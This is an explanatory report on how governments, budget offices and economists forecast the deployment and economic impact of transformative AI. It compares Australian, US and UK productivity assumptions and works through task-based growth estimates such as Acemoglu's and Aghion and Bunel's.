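# How Governments and Companies Forecast the Deployment of Transformative AI

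## What is being forecast, by whom and for what purpose

To plan ahead, governments and companies estimate how fast the economy will grow, how many accountants it will employ, how much electricity a region will use, and how many computer chips to order. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects all of these. A forecast of AI's deployment estimates how widely people will use AI and what that use will change. Some researchers think the change could be as large as the industrial revolution, and AI with an effect that large is called transformative AI.

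The question has become pressing because AI's capabilities have grown faster than its visible effects. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists recent feats of AI that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), finds that measured use of AI has grown rapidly but that its effects on the labour market have so far been relatively muted. Even so, in July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

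### How large a change counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effect on the world, so a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually means a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.

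Karnofsky thought this first definition left too much to judgment and added a second, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance or weapons technology might. He conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters to planners because the first two routes in the second definition concern what AI can do, so an AI system could meet the wage threshold when hardly any employers had bought it.

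Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the foundation had in mind. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was larger than that from any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars. The chart conveys the scale but doesn't set a threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, says it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

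Economists have tried to define transformative AI numerically. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) list several possible measures. One is annual output growth of at least 30 percent, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Another is the share of human tasks that AI can automate, but they object that the list of human tasks keeps changing, since machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. They later preferred a productivity measure, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (output growth not explained by more labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. The two growth thresholds are far apart, as the arithmetic below shows.

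### Capability and deployment

Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is the use of AI in firms, governments and households, and the reorganisation of work that goes with it.

Suppose a forecaster predicts, correctly, that within a year an AI system will review commercial contracts as well as a lawyer. To estimate the effect on a law firm's costs, the forecaster still needs to know how many of the firm's contracts will go through the system and how much the firm will save on each. Suppose contract review makes up a tenth of the firm's costs and the AI halves the cost of reviewing each contract it handles. If it handles one contract in five, the firm's total costs fall by 1 percent. If it handles every contract, they fall by 5 percent. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but the share of contracts it handles depends on whether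 clients accept the work, whether insurers cover it, and whether the partners have rearranged who checks what. For the same reason, the model that Korinek and colleagues built has separate inputs for the tasks AI affects, how widely people use it on them, and the gain per task.

Most published AI forecasts stop at the first of these steps. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, went through the main methods:

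- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities.
- Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool the guesses of many participants.
- Compute-centric models estimate when the computing power available for AI will reach some reference point, such as the capacity of a human brain, or how fast progress will go once AI helps with AI research.
- Trend extrapolation extends measured curves, for example of test scores.

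The review finds that most of these methods forecast demonstrations of capability, and fewer directly forecast deployment or wider change in society. It describes three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then it enters widely used products and workflows; then it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or national security on a significant scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

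The review is a synthesis, not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of its prose, which the human team then checked and revised. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The review's summary attributes the later date to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but its chapter on methods lists the same 69-year gap as an effect of how the question was framed. If framing explains the gap, it shows how unstable such answers are and very little about how long deployment takes. The gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of the delay between capability and deployment.

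Sarma and colleagues treat the length of the lag between capability and deployment as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. Those who expect a long lag point to electricity, which took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. They also point to regulation, liability and the time needed to build physical plant. According to work by the economist Ben Jones, summarised in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption also limit the pace of research, even where intelligence is plentiful. Those who expect a short lag answer that software reaches its users immediately over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and that sufficiently capable systems could work on the obstacles to their own adoption. Electricity is a weak comparison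 because it could not help with its own adoption, but sign-ups are weak evidence too, since people can open an account without reorganising their work. Neither comparison settles how long the lag will be, so a planner who starts from a capability date has to justify an estimate of the lag separately.

### Who forecasts, and for which decision

Six kinds of institution produce most of the numbers on which AI's deployment bears, and they need them for quite different things.

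| Forecaster | What it estimates | Decision the estimate serves |
|---|---|---|
| Budget offices | Growth, tax revenue, spending and public debt, often ten years ahead or more | Whether a legislature can afford a proposed law |
| Treasuries | Much the same quantities, from inside the government | Tax rates, spending plans, borrowing |
| Statistical agencies | Employment by occupation and industry | Training places, courses, career advice |
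| Energy planners | Electricity consumption and peak demand | Which power stations and lines to build, and where |
| AI developers | Revenue and the need for computing power | How many chips and data centres to commit to |
| Adopting firms | Savings, sales and staffing | What to buy, whom to hire, which work to reorganise |

Which forecasting errors do the most harm depends on the decision the forecast informs. A budget office can revise its growth forecast the next year, though the error does some damage to its reputation and to any law passed in the meantime. A utility that builds a power station for data centres that never open is left with it for decades, and if it builds too little, customers wait for a connection. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields of policy. They argue that safety and security measures should respond to capability, because a dangerous system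 can do harm before many people use it, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. The advice on labour and education holds only if those effects arrive slowly enough for training programmes to respond.

AI developers are unusual forecasters because they are also paying to bring about the future they forecast. Sarma and colleagues treat the large technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast, and give it weight because the firms are committing real money. They also give two reasons to discount it. The biggest investors often make the boldest claims about timing, so the claims and the spending are not independent evidence. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will build transformative AI first, without having concluded that anyone will build it soon.

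### From use to growth

Budget offices and treasuries mostly meet AI through one quantity, the growth rate of the economy. Growth accounting is the standard way of taking that rate apart. Output depends on how much labour people supply, how much capital (machines, buildings, software) they work with, and how productively they combine the two. In growth rates:

*growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour*

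TFP stands for total factor productivity. The weight α is capital's share of national income and 1 − α is labour's share, which Korinek and colleagues put at about 60 percent for the United States today. If TFP grows by 0.9 percent a year, capital by 2 percent and hours worked by 0.5 percent, output grows by 0.9 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2 percent. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grows by 1.5 percent, the difference between the growth rates of output and hours.

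*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how AI can enter this sum as additional capital or by raising TFP through better efficiency, innovation and decisions. These effects can occur at different times. A new data centre adds to the capital stock when it opens, while TFP rises when an insurer or a hospital gets more done with the staff and equipment it already has, which depends on deployment. TFP is also a residual, calculated as what remains after counting labour and capital, so no agency observes it directly and errors in the other terms end up in it.

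The identity also lets us compare the two proposed thresholds for transformative AI. In the example, three to five times the usual TFP growth means 2.7 to 4.5 percent a year. With labour and capital growing as before, output would grow by about 4 to 6 percent a year. If investment rose until capital grew as fast as output, output would grow by 5 to 8 percent. Both ranges would be extraordinary for a rich country but are far below 30 percent, so two economists can agree that AI will be "transformative" while their growth forecasts differ severalfold.

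An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10 percent it doubles in about 7 years, and at 30 percent in under 3. Over a ten-year budget window, the first economy grows to 1.22 times its starting size, the second to 2.6 times, and the third to nearly 14 times. Small forecasting errors matter too. If growth is 2.5 percent a year when the budget office expected 2, the economy is 5 percent larger than forecast after ten years, and much of the tax base is larger as well.

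### Baselines, projections, scenarios and discontinuities

A projection calculates what would happen under stated assumptions. A forecast also claims that the result is likely. An institution's baseline is the central projection it publishes and uses for planning, and it usually assumes that the law will stay the same. If a temporary tax cut is due to expire, such a baseline assumes it will expire, even if every party has promised to renew it. People who quote a baseline as what the government "expects" are therefore often misreading it.

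A scenario describes one possible future in detail, with or without a probability. Korinek and colleagues offer three for the United States up to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. GDP in 2030 is higher than it would be without AI by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, half the 30 percent marker, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed. The model leaves out business cycles, financial disruption and rapid advances in robotics, so its estimates could be too high or too low.

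The extreme scenario would be a discontinuity, meaning a change in the level or growth rate of a series that is much larger than its past variation. The computing power used to train the leading AI models has grown about fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to the RAND review, so another year of such rapid growth would continue the trend, whereas a jump in national economic growth from 2 percent to 15 percent would be a discontinuity. Extrapolation can forecast steady growth well, even when it is fast, but it cannot predict a discontinuity because it assumes that past trends continue.

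A single central estimate is a poor summary of this kind of uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues write that AGI could change society radically or could turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. They warn that under exponential growth a mean or median prediction may be of little use for decisions. Suppose a treasury sees an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth. The median is 2 percent, which leaves out the case that would upset its plans, and the mean is 4.6 percent, which it expects in neither case.

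Waiting for better data may not help for a while, although it is a sound approach to most economic questions. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted labour-market effects so far fit both the modest scenario and the first years of a more extreme one. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

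## How budget offices turn AI into a growth rate

Budget offices have to publish a single economic projection before anyone can tell which scenario is under way. Most first project how many hours people will work and how much capital will be available, then choose a rate of productivity growth, usually based on past growth. Finally, they consider whether to add to that rate to account for AI.

### Projecting labour and capital

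Australia's Treasury publishes a 40-year projection, the Intergenerational Report, every few years. The *Treasury Submission to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (March 2026) explains how Treasury economists break growth into "three Ps": population, participation in the labour force, and productivity. Population and participation largely determine how many hours Australians work, so GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours plus the growth in productivity.

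The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), published in September, projects that GDP will grow by an average of 2 percent a year until 2065–66, down from 3 percent over the previous 40 years. Productivity growth accounts for 1.2 points of the 2 percent, which leaves about 0.8 points for growth in hours worked. Treasury attributes the slowdown mainly to slower population growth and ageing, so the lower forecast does not mainly reflect its view of AI.

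The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the British government's official forecasts, builds its projection in finer steps. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), a 50-year projection published in July, starts from an official projection that the UK population will peak at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s. A cohort model then projects labour force participation at each age, based on how successive generations have entered and left the labour market. The OBR holds unemployment at just over 4 percent and the average working week at about 32 hours. On these assumptions the workforce hardly grows over the 50 years, so nearly all of the projected GDP growth of about 1.5 percent a year comes from productivity.

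These labour projections allow AI to have little effect on how many people work. The OBR's cohort model does not explicitly respond to changes in wages, and a fixed unemployment rate rules out mass job losses by assumption. Any effect of AI on this baseline must come through output per hour.

Capital is the next step, and the OBR took it for the first time in 2026. Subtracting growth in hours from both sides of the growth-accounting sum in the previous section gives

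*growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour*

where α is again capital's share of national income. Economists call the last term capital deepening. It tends to move together with TFP, because higher TFP makes investment more profitable and firms respond by adding capital. When the OBR raises TFP growth by 0.3 points a year in an alternative scenario, capital deepening rises by another 0.1. A forecaster who credits AI with a gain in TFP therefore ends up with a somewhat larger gain in labour productivity.

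### Taking productivity from the past

Productivity is the hardest of these quantities to project, and over several decades it matters most. The Australian Treasury says it is difficult to predict because an unexpected innovation or a geopolitical shock could move it either way, so it assumes a growth rate based on long-run trends and on what other countries do. Until 2022 it assumed 1.5 percent a year, then close to the average of the previous 30 years. In 2022 it lowered the assumption to 1.2 percent, close to the average of the previous 20 years, and it has kept that figure since.

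A productivity forecast based on past growth depends heavily on how many years are averaged. Treasury's figures put average productivity growth at 2.4 percent a year in both the 1960s and the 1970s, 1.2 percent in the 1980s, 2.3 percent in the 1990s, 1.4 percent in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Averaging backwards from 2019 gives 1.1 percent over ten years, about 1.25 percent over twenty, 1.6 percent over thirty and 1.8 percent over sixty. Shortening the window from thirty years to twenty removes the 1990s, the last decade of fast growth, which Treasury links to economic reform, macroeconomic stability and technological innovation.

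There is a good argument for the shorter window, because productivity growth has slowed across rich countries, Australians increasingly work in services, and an average going back to the early 1990s reflects a different economy. But a window that excludes the 1990s leaves out some of the most relevant evidence about what a powerful new technology might do.

Any past average already reflects the effects of new technology. The 20 years behind the 1.2 percent figure brought smartphones, cloud computing and online retailing, and the data include whatever those did for productivity. AI justifies an addition only if it will raise productivity by more than the technologies of that period did. If it only replaces their effects as they fade, the right addition is zero. So a forecaster can think AI very important and still leave the average unchanged, but should then explain what would have happened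 to productivity without AI.

Australian forecasters have been overconfident about productivity growth before. The Australian Treasury's *Sensitivity analysis of long–run economic and spending projections*, an appendix to the 2015 Intergenerational Report, tested only rates from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. The assumption Treasury adopted seven years later was well outside that range. A later edition of the report, launched by Josh Frydenberg as Treasurer, still used the 30-year average of 1.5 percent, although growth had averaged 1 percent over the most recent decade, according to an analysis on the investment site Firstlinks.

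Other countries use similar methods but reach different numbers. The Australian submission lists long-term productivity assumptions of 0.9 percent for New Zealand's treasury and 0.8 percent for Canada's finance department. In the New Zealand Treasury's *Budget Economic and Fiscal Update 2026 Projections* (2026), most variables settle at stable rates based on recent actual and forecast performance, and any that start elsewhere move there gradually. According to the Australian submission, other agencies have also lowered their productivity assumptions over the past five years, a period in which generative AI was coming into general use.

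### Australia: a new role for AI and the same 1.2 percent

Treasury changed how it described AI during 2026 but kept the same productivity figure. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* says AI could boost global productivity and growth. The March submission describes AI as an upside risk to Australian productivity, "potentially very significant, but uncertain", and contrasts it with the risks from climate change and trade barriers.

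By September, AI had become part of the case for the central number. Shorouk News' *أستراليا تعتزم الاعتماد على الذكاء الاصطناعي لقيادة نمو الاقتصاد في العقود المقبلة*, an Arabic article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes to the Intergenerational Report the expectation that wider AI adoption will help productivity growth reach 1.2 percent. Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* gives a similar account of a separate Treasury paper on AI.

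In March, AI was a reason productivity growth might exceed 1.2 percent, but by September it was a reason to expect growth to reach 1.2 percent at all. If Treasury's central forecast now includes AI and is still 1.2 percent, Treasury must implicitly expect less growth without AI than it did before. Recent data make that plausible. Productivity fell by 0.7 percent in 2024–25, then rose by 1 percent over the year to December 2025. Mining Day's *Government's debt mountain will keep on rising under productivity rate, analysis shows* reports that Treasury has delayed the expected return to 1.2 percent by four years, and that the Reserve Bank of Australia expects only 0.6 percent for the next year and a half and 0.7 percent in late 2027 and 2028. Rising from 0.7 to 1.2 percent requires another half a percentage point of annual growth, which has to come from AI, other reforms or an unexplained return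 to the average.

Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reports that a Treasury brief described AI as a tool that could provide productivity gains of 1.2 percent a year by 2030. This figure is more likely to be total productivity growth, with AI as one contributor, because it exactly matches Treasury's assumption for the total. Read literally, the description would attribute all of that growth to AI.

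Treasury's Intergenerational Report calls AI "a defining influence" on the economy over the next 40 years, but it keeps the productivity assumption Treasury made in 2023. Three weeks before the report, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said in a speech that AI was shaping up to be "the biggest economic transformation in our lifetime" (Australian Treasury, 2026). Bill Browne, writing in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute think tank, argued that "the words don't match the numbers". He counted 478 mentions of AI in the report, compared with 399 of productivity, and said the assumed rate was also the one Australia had ten years ago, before ChatGPT existed.

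Browne finds the same pattern at the Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body on economic reform, which estimated that AI would add between A$26 billion and A$116 billion to annual output in ten years' time. That is about 1 to 4 percent of today's A$2.7 trillion economy, or 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. He argues that if those estimates are right, AI will have fallen far short of the human-level intelligence its developers promise.

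His complaint about the presentation is fair. A government that tells people to prepare for the biggest transformation of their lives, and then bases its budget on the average productivity growth of the last 20 years, ought to explain how the two fit together. But an unchanged total doesn't prove that Treasury expects little from AI. If productivity growth would otherwise have stayed near 0.7 percent, then by assuming 1.2 percent, Treasury is attributing half a percentage point a year to AI and whatever else raises growth, which would be a generous estimate for any budget office. The total alone isn't enough to tell whether Treasury assumes this or expects little from AI.

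MacroBusiness' *Labor glosses over productivity recession* (2026), by contrast, calls the same 1.2 percent overly optimistic given recent performance. Asked about the assumption after the launch, Chalmers said that it had upside risks too, so 1.2 percent struck a good balance, according to Shorouk News. His officials had already told a Senate hearing, reported by Shepparton News, that the year's budget did not improve the outlook for productivity growth and at best made them more confident in 1.2 percent.

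The balance of risks depends on their size as well as their likelihood. Suppose Treasury saw a one-in-ten chance that AI would raise productivity growth to 5 percent a year. For the mean across all outcomes to be 1.2 percent, growth in the other nine cases would have to average just under 0.8 percent. So 1.2 percent can be a sensible median but too low as a mean. Treasury describes the upside from AI as potentially very significant, which suggests that the median and mean differ.

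### The United States: a small addition and a large assumption

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget projections for the US Congress, includes AI in its February 2026 baseline. It expects wider adoption of generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would make output in 2036 about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise be (CBO 2026).

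CBO's projection is a forecast of deployment in the sense used earlier, because it assumes that the use of AI will spread further. It does not depend on AI becoming able to do most human work. The addition for AI is hard to see in the GDP figures because other forces, such as slower growth in the labour supply as the population ages, work against it. For the years after 2026, CBO's projections of GDP growth are generally the same as those it made in January 2025.

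A 1 percent gain in output from AI does not change the direction of American public debt. CBO projects federal debt of 120 percent of GDP in 2036. If output that year were 1 percent lower and the debt unchanged, the ratio would be about 121 percent. The real difference would be somewhat larger, because a smaller economy also produces less tax revenue.

The US administration, by contrast, assumes GDP growth of 3 percent a year. If hours grew by 0.5 percent a year, as in the previous section's example, productivity would have to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The Australian submission gives CBO's long-term assumption for productivity growth as 1.4 percent. With the same growth in hours, GDP would then grow by 1.9 percent a year. After ten years, GDP would be about 11 percent higher under the administration's assumption than under CBO's. CBO's addition for AI would close less than a tenth of that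 gap.

Disagreement about AI doesn't explain the whole gap between CBO's growth forecast and the administration's. CBO assumes that current law generally stays in place, while an administration's budget normally assumes that Congress will adopt its policies and that they will work. An administration also benefits from forecasting faster growth, which makes its tax and spending plans look more affordable.

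### The United Kingdom: the central judgement and the upper estimate

The OBR's July report gives two different AI figures, only one of which relates to the baseline. In that baseline, productivity growth rises over ten years from 1.0 percent a year to a long-term rate of 1.5 percent, and averages 1.4 percent over the 50 years. Total factor productivity growth rises from 0.8 to 1.0 percent. Capital deepening from business investment adds another 0.2 percentage points by the early 2040s, and public investment contributes less.

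The OBR attributes the 0.2-point rise in TFP growth to the fading effects of Brexit and the growing effects of AI, but does not divide the rise between them in its discussion of productivity. Its central judgement is therefore that AI adds some part of 0.2 points to annual growth, plus the effect of any extra investment AI brings.

The OBR surveyed other people's estimates of how much AI will raise annual productivity growth. The more optimistic estimates are as high as 0.8 percentage points, and the more cautious ones are less than 0.2, largely because they are based on AI affecting a smaller share of tasks. The OBR's own baseline forecast includes at most about a quarter of the 0.8 points.

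The upper estimate doesn't appear in the OBR's alternative scenarios either. In the optimistic scenario, TFP growth rises to 1.3 percent, similar to its average in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. This raises productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year and leaves GDP almost 17 percent above the baseline in 2075–76. In the pessimistic scenario, TFP growth falls to 0.2 percent, its average since 2009, and GDP ends up about 35 percent below the baseline. Both scenarios are based on past British growth rates, so neither can show what would happen if AI affected the economy in a new way.

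Adding the 0.8-point estimate to the baseline average of 1.4 percent gives productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year, which is still below the average of about 2.5 percent a year between 1975 and 2007. The OBR's baseline also assumes that productivity growth will rise by a full percentage point from its recent rate, and AI can account for only a small part of that rise. Output per hour has grown by only about half a percent a year since the financial crisis, and the OBR's long-term rate of 1.5 percent is halfway between that and the earlier 2.5 percent. The OBR chose this rate because it thinks that whatever has been holding productivity back will last longer than it once expected but will not be permanent.

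The OBR had already cut its medium-term forecast of trend productivity growth in November 2025, to 0.7 percent in 2026, rising to 1.0 percent by 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). In *Trend setters*, Thwaites and Christensen (2025) had expected this assumption to be a key reason for tax rises in that month's Budget. Adding a few tenths of a point to the forecast for AI, or subtracting them for other reasons, can therefore affect taxes within months.

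The autumn 2026 forecast gives no sign of a new judgement on AI. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, runs only to 2031–32, so it doesn't replace the 50-year projection or its range of AI estimates. Hall-Strutt's summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026), attributes the changes in the outlook to energy prices, inflation, interest rates and Budget decisions. The forecast has boxes on special topics such as energy shocks and revisions to historical statistics, but none on AI.

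*UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year amid Iran war* (LBC, 2026) reports that the OBR expects GDP to grow by 1.8 percent in 2029, 1.7 percent in 2030 and 1.6 percent in 2031, slightly faster than in its previous forecast. This is weak evidence that the OBR has become more hopeful about AI, because it also cut its growth forecast for 2027 from 1.6 percent to 1 percent, and an economy often grows faster for a while as it recovers from a bad year.

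### What a few tenths of a point amount to

Put side by side, the three baselines differ less in their productivity assumptions than in how they treat AI.

| Institution | Date | Horizon | Productivity growth a year | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Treasury | September 2026 | 2065–66 | 1.2 percent | Part of the 1.2 percent |
| CBO | February 2026 | 2036 | 1.4 percent (long-term assumption) | About 0.1 point |
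| OBR | July 2026 | 2075–76 | 1.4 percent on average | Part of a 0.2-point rise in TFP growth |

The horizons matter as much as the rates because growth compounds. The next table starts from the Australian assumption and shows how much output per hour would rise in total at slightly different rates.

| Productivity growth a year | Rise after 10 years | Rise after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | 13 percent | 61 percent |
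| 1.3 percent | 14 percent | 68 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 16 percent | 81 percent |
| 2.0 percent | 22 percent | 121 percent |

Over a ten-year budget window, an extra 0.1 point of annual growth barely changes output per hour, and even 2 percent growth leaves it only about 8 percent higher than 1.2 percent growth does. After 40 years, that gap is 37 percent. Treasury's switch from the 30-year average to the 20-year average, which had nothing to do with AI, lowered its projection of output per hour 40 years ahead by about 11 percent.

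The step from 1.2 to 2.0 percent happens to equal the OBR's upper estimate for AI, so the bottom row shows roughly what Australian productivity would look like if that estimate were right and the gain lasted. Forecasters often don't state how long they assume the gain will last. If AI added 0.8 points a year for ten years and growth then returned to 1.2 percent, output per hour after 40 years would be about 8 percent above the baseline, and the gap would have stopped widening after the first decade. A forecaster who uses a ten-year estimate of AI's effect in a 40-year projection therefore has to decide whether AI will keep adding to productivity growth, or raise productivity to a higher level once and leave it growing at the old rate.

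## How task-by-task estimates of AI's effect are built

Many published estimates of AI's contribution to growth use the same short calculation. Economists divide the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a complaint, then estimate how many of these tasks firms will use AI for and how much cheaper AI will make each one. Acemoglu (2025) set out the usual form of this calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and his inputs imply that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different inputs into the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got nearly 7 percent.

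### The formula and Hulten's theorem

The formula multiplies two shares by a saving:

*TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × average cost saving on them*

Task-by-task estimates use four inputs. The first is the share of tasks that are exposed, meaning that AI could perform them or substantially speed them up. The second is the share of exposed tasks where AI would save more than it costs, since firms leave the others to their staff. The third is the average labour saving on the tasks where firms use AI. Trials of AI mostly measure savings in workers' time, but tasks also need offices, equipment and software, so economists multiply the labour saving by a fourth input, labour's share of the cost.

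This looks too simple, since cheaper tasks should also change what firms make, whom they employ and what they charge. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 explains why the formula can ignore those responses when the changes are small. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises aggregate TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's weight:

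*growth of aggregate TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (weight × growth of productivity in that activity)*

The weight is the activity's sales divided by GDP or, in a model made up of tasks, the task's share of all spending. If a task accounts for 2 percent of spending and its cost falls by 5 percent, the economy saves 0.1 percent of its resources. Firms will also rearrange their work to use more of the cheaper task, but after a small price change this adds almost nothing to the savings, because they had already chosen the cheapest arrangement at the old prices.

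A large change also shifts the weights. For a task that accounts for a tenth of all spending, the next table compares the theorem's approximation (with cost changes measured in logarithms) with the exact gain in two hypothetical economies. In the first, tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so when a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use only 0.5 percent more of it relative to the other. In the second, the elasticity is 2.

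| Fall in the task's cost | Approximate gain | Exact gain, poor substitutes | Exact gain, good substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 percent | 6 percent | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 26 percent | 15 percent | 90 percent |

If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further saving matters less. The share grows if they are good substitutes. The approximation can therefore be too high or too low, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from below 1 to above 1.

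Korinek and colleagues, who use 0.5, checked the approximation in their model of the American economy. In their substantial scenario, the approximation gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent by 2030, compared with the exact figure of 2.9 percent. In their extreme scenario, their inputs imply about 15.5 percent by the approximation, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. These errors are small compared with the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's result and Aghion and Bunel's.

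### The same formula with two sets of inputs

Acemoglu took his exposure figure from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could significantly cut the time a task takes. Their ratings imply that exposed tasks produce about 20 percent of GDP. For the share worth doing with AI he used 23 percent, from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. For the labour saving he averaged two trials, one that found a 14 percent gain among customer service staff and one that found 40 percent among professionals doing written work. Labour's share of the cost is 53.5 percent in the version of his inputs given in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that compares the two papers. The product is

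*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066*

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 percent, which is what the formula yields with a labour share of 57 percent.

Aghion and Bunel kept that 57 percent and changed the rest:

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068*

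This is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The annual figure is almost the same number as Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade, so quoting either without its period could lead to a tenfold error.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 | 47 percent |
| Share worth doing with AI | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 | 33 percent |
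| Labour saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 | 17 percent |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 | 3 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | 10.3 | |

The last column divides the gap in proportion to the logarithm of each ratio, the natural way to split a difference between two products. Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap. If Acemoglu had changed only that input, his estimate would have tripled to 2 percent over the decade.

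The two exposure figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks, while Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the abilities jobs require and found 60 percent exposure in the United States and 68 percent in the United Kingdom. A second study that rated tasks found 18.5 percent in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's number. Aghion and Bunel also assume that the 60 percent figure is similar to the exposed share of GDP, which holds if exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. The largest part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define exposure, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on how good AI will become.

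Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about the share of tasks worth doing with AI. The 23 percent figure is for American firms at the AI prices of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will get no cheaper. The study behind it also calculated how the share would change if costs fell. At a 22 percent annual decline, which Aghion and Bunel take from research on recent computing costs, the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. Both figures are for computer vision, and firms may find language models worth using on a larger or smaller share of tasks.

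Their 40 percent labour saving is less secure. They raised the customer service gain to 25 percent, the level it reached after a few months, and added a trial in which programmers gained 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left that trial out because its task was too narrowly defined. They also treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in labour cost. But a worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs only about 29 percent less per unit of output, which would lower their estimate to 0.49 points a year. Acemoglu's 27 percent would need a similar correction.

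Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but it comes from a chosen set of inputs, not a probability distribution. Using all the lowest inputs they consider plausible gives 0.07 points a year, and using all the highest gives 1.24. They also made a second estimate based on earlier technological waves. Productivity growth rose by 0.8 points in the United States with computers and the internet, and by 1.3 points in Europe with electricity. This comparison avoids having to define exposure, but it assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as those technologies did.

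### Adding up industry by industry

A single exposure figure for the whole economy hides large differences between industries such as banking and construction. OECD economists therefore apply the formula to each industry and add up the results. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI raises annual TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points and annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

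BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, a consultancy's model of the British economy that adds up industries in much the same way, gives the calculation for each industry as

*TFP gain = productivity gain per worker using AI × exposure × rise in the share of firms using AI*

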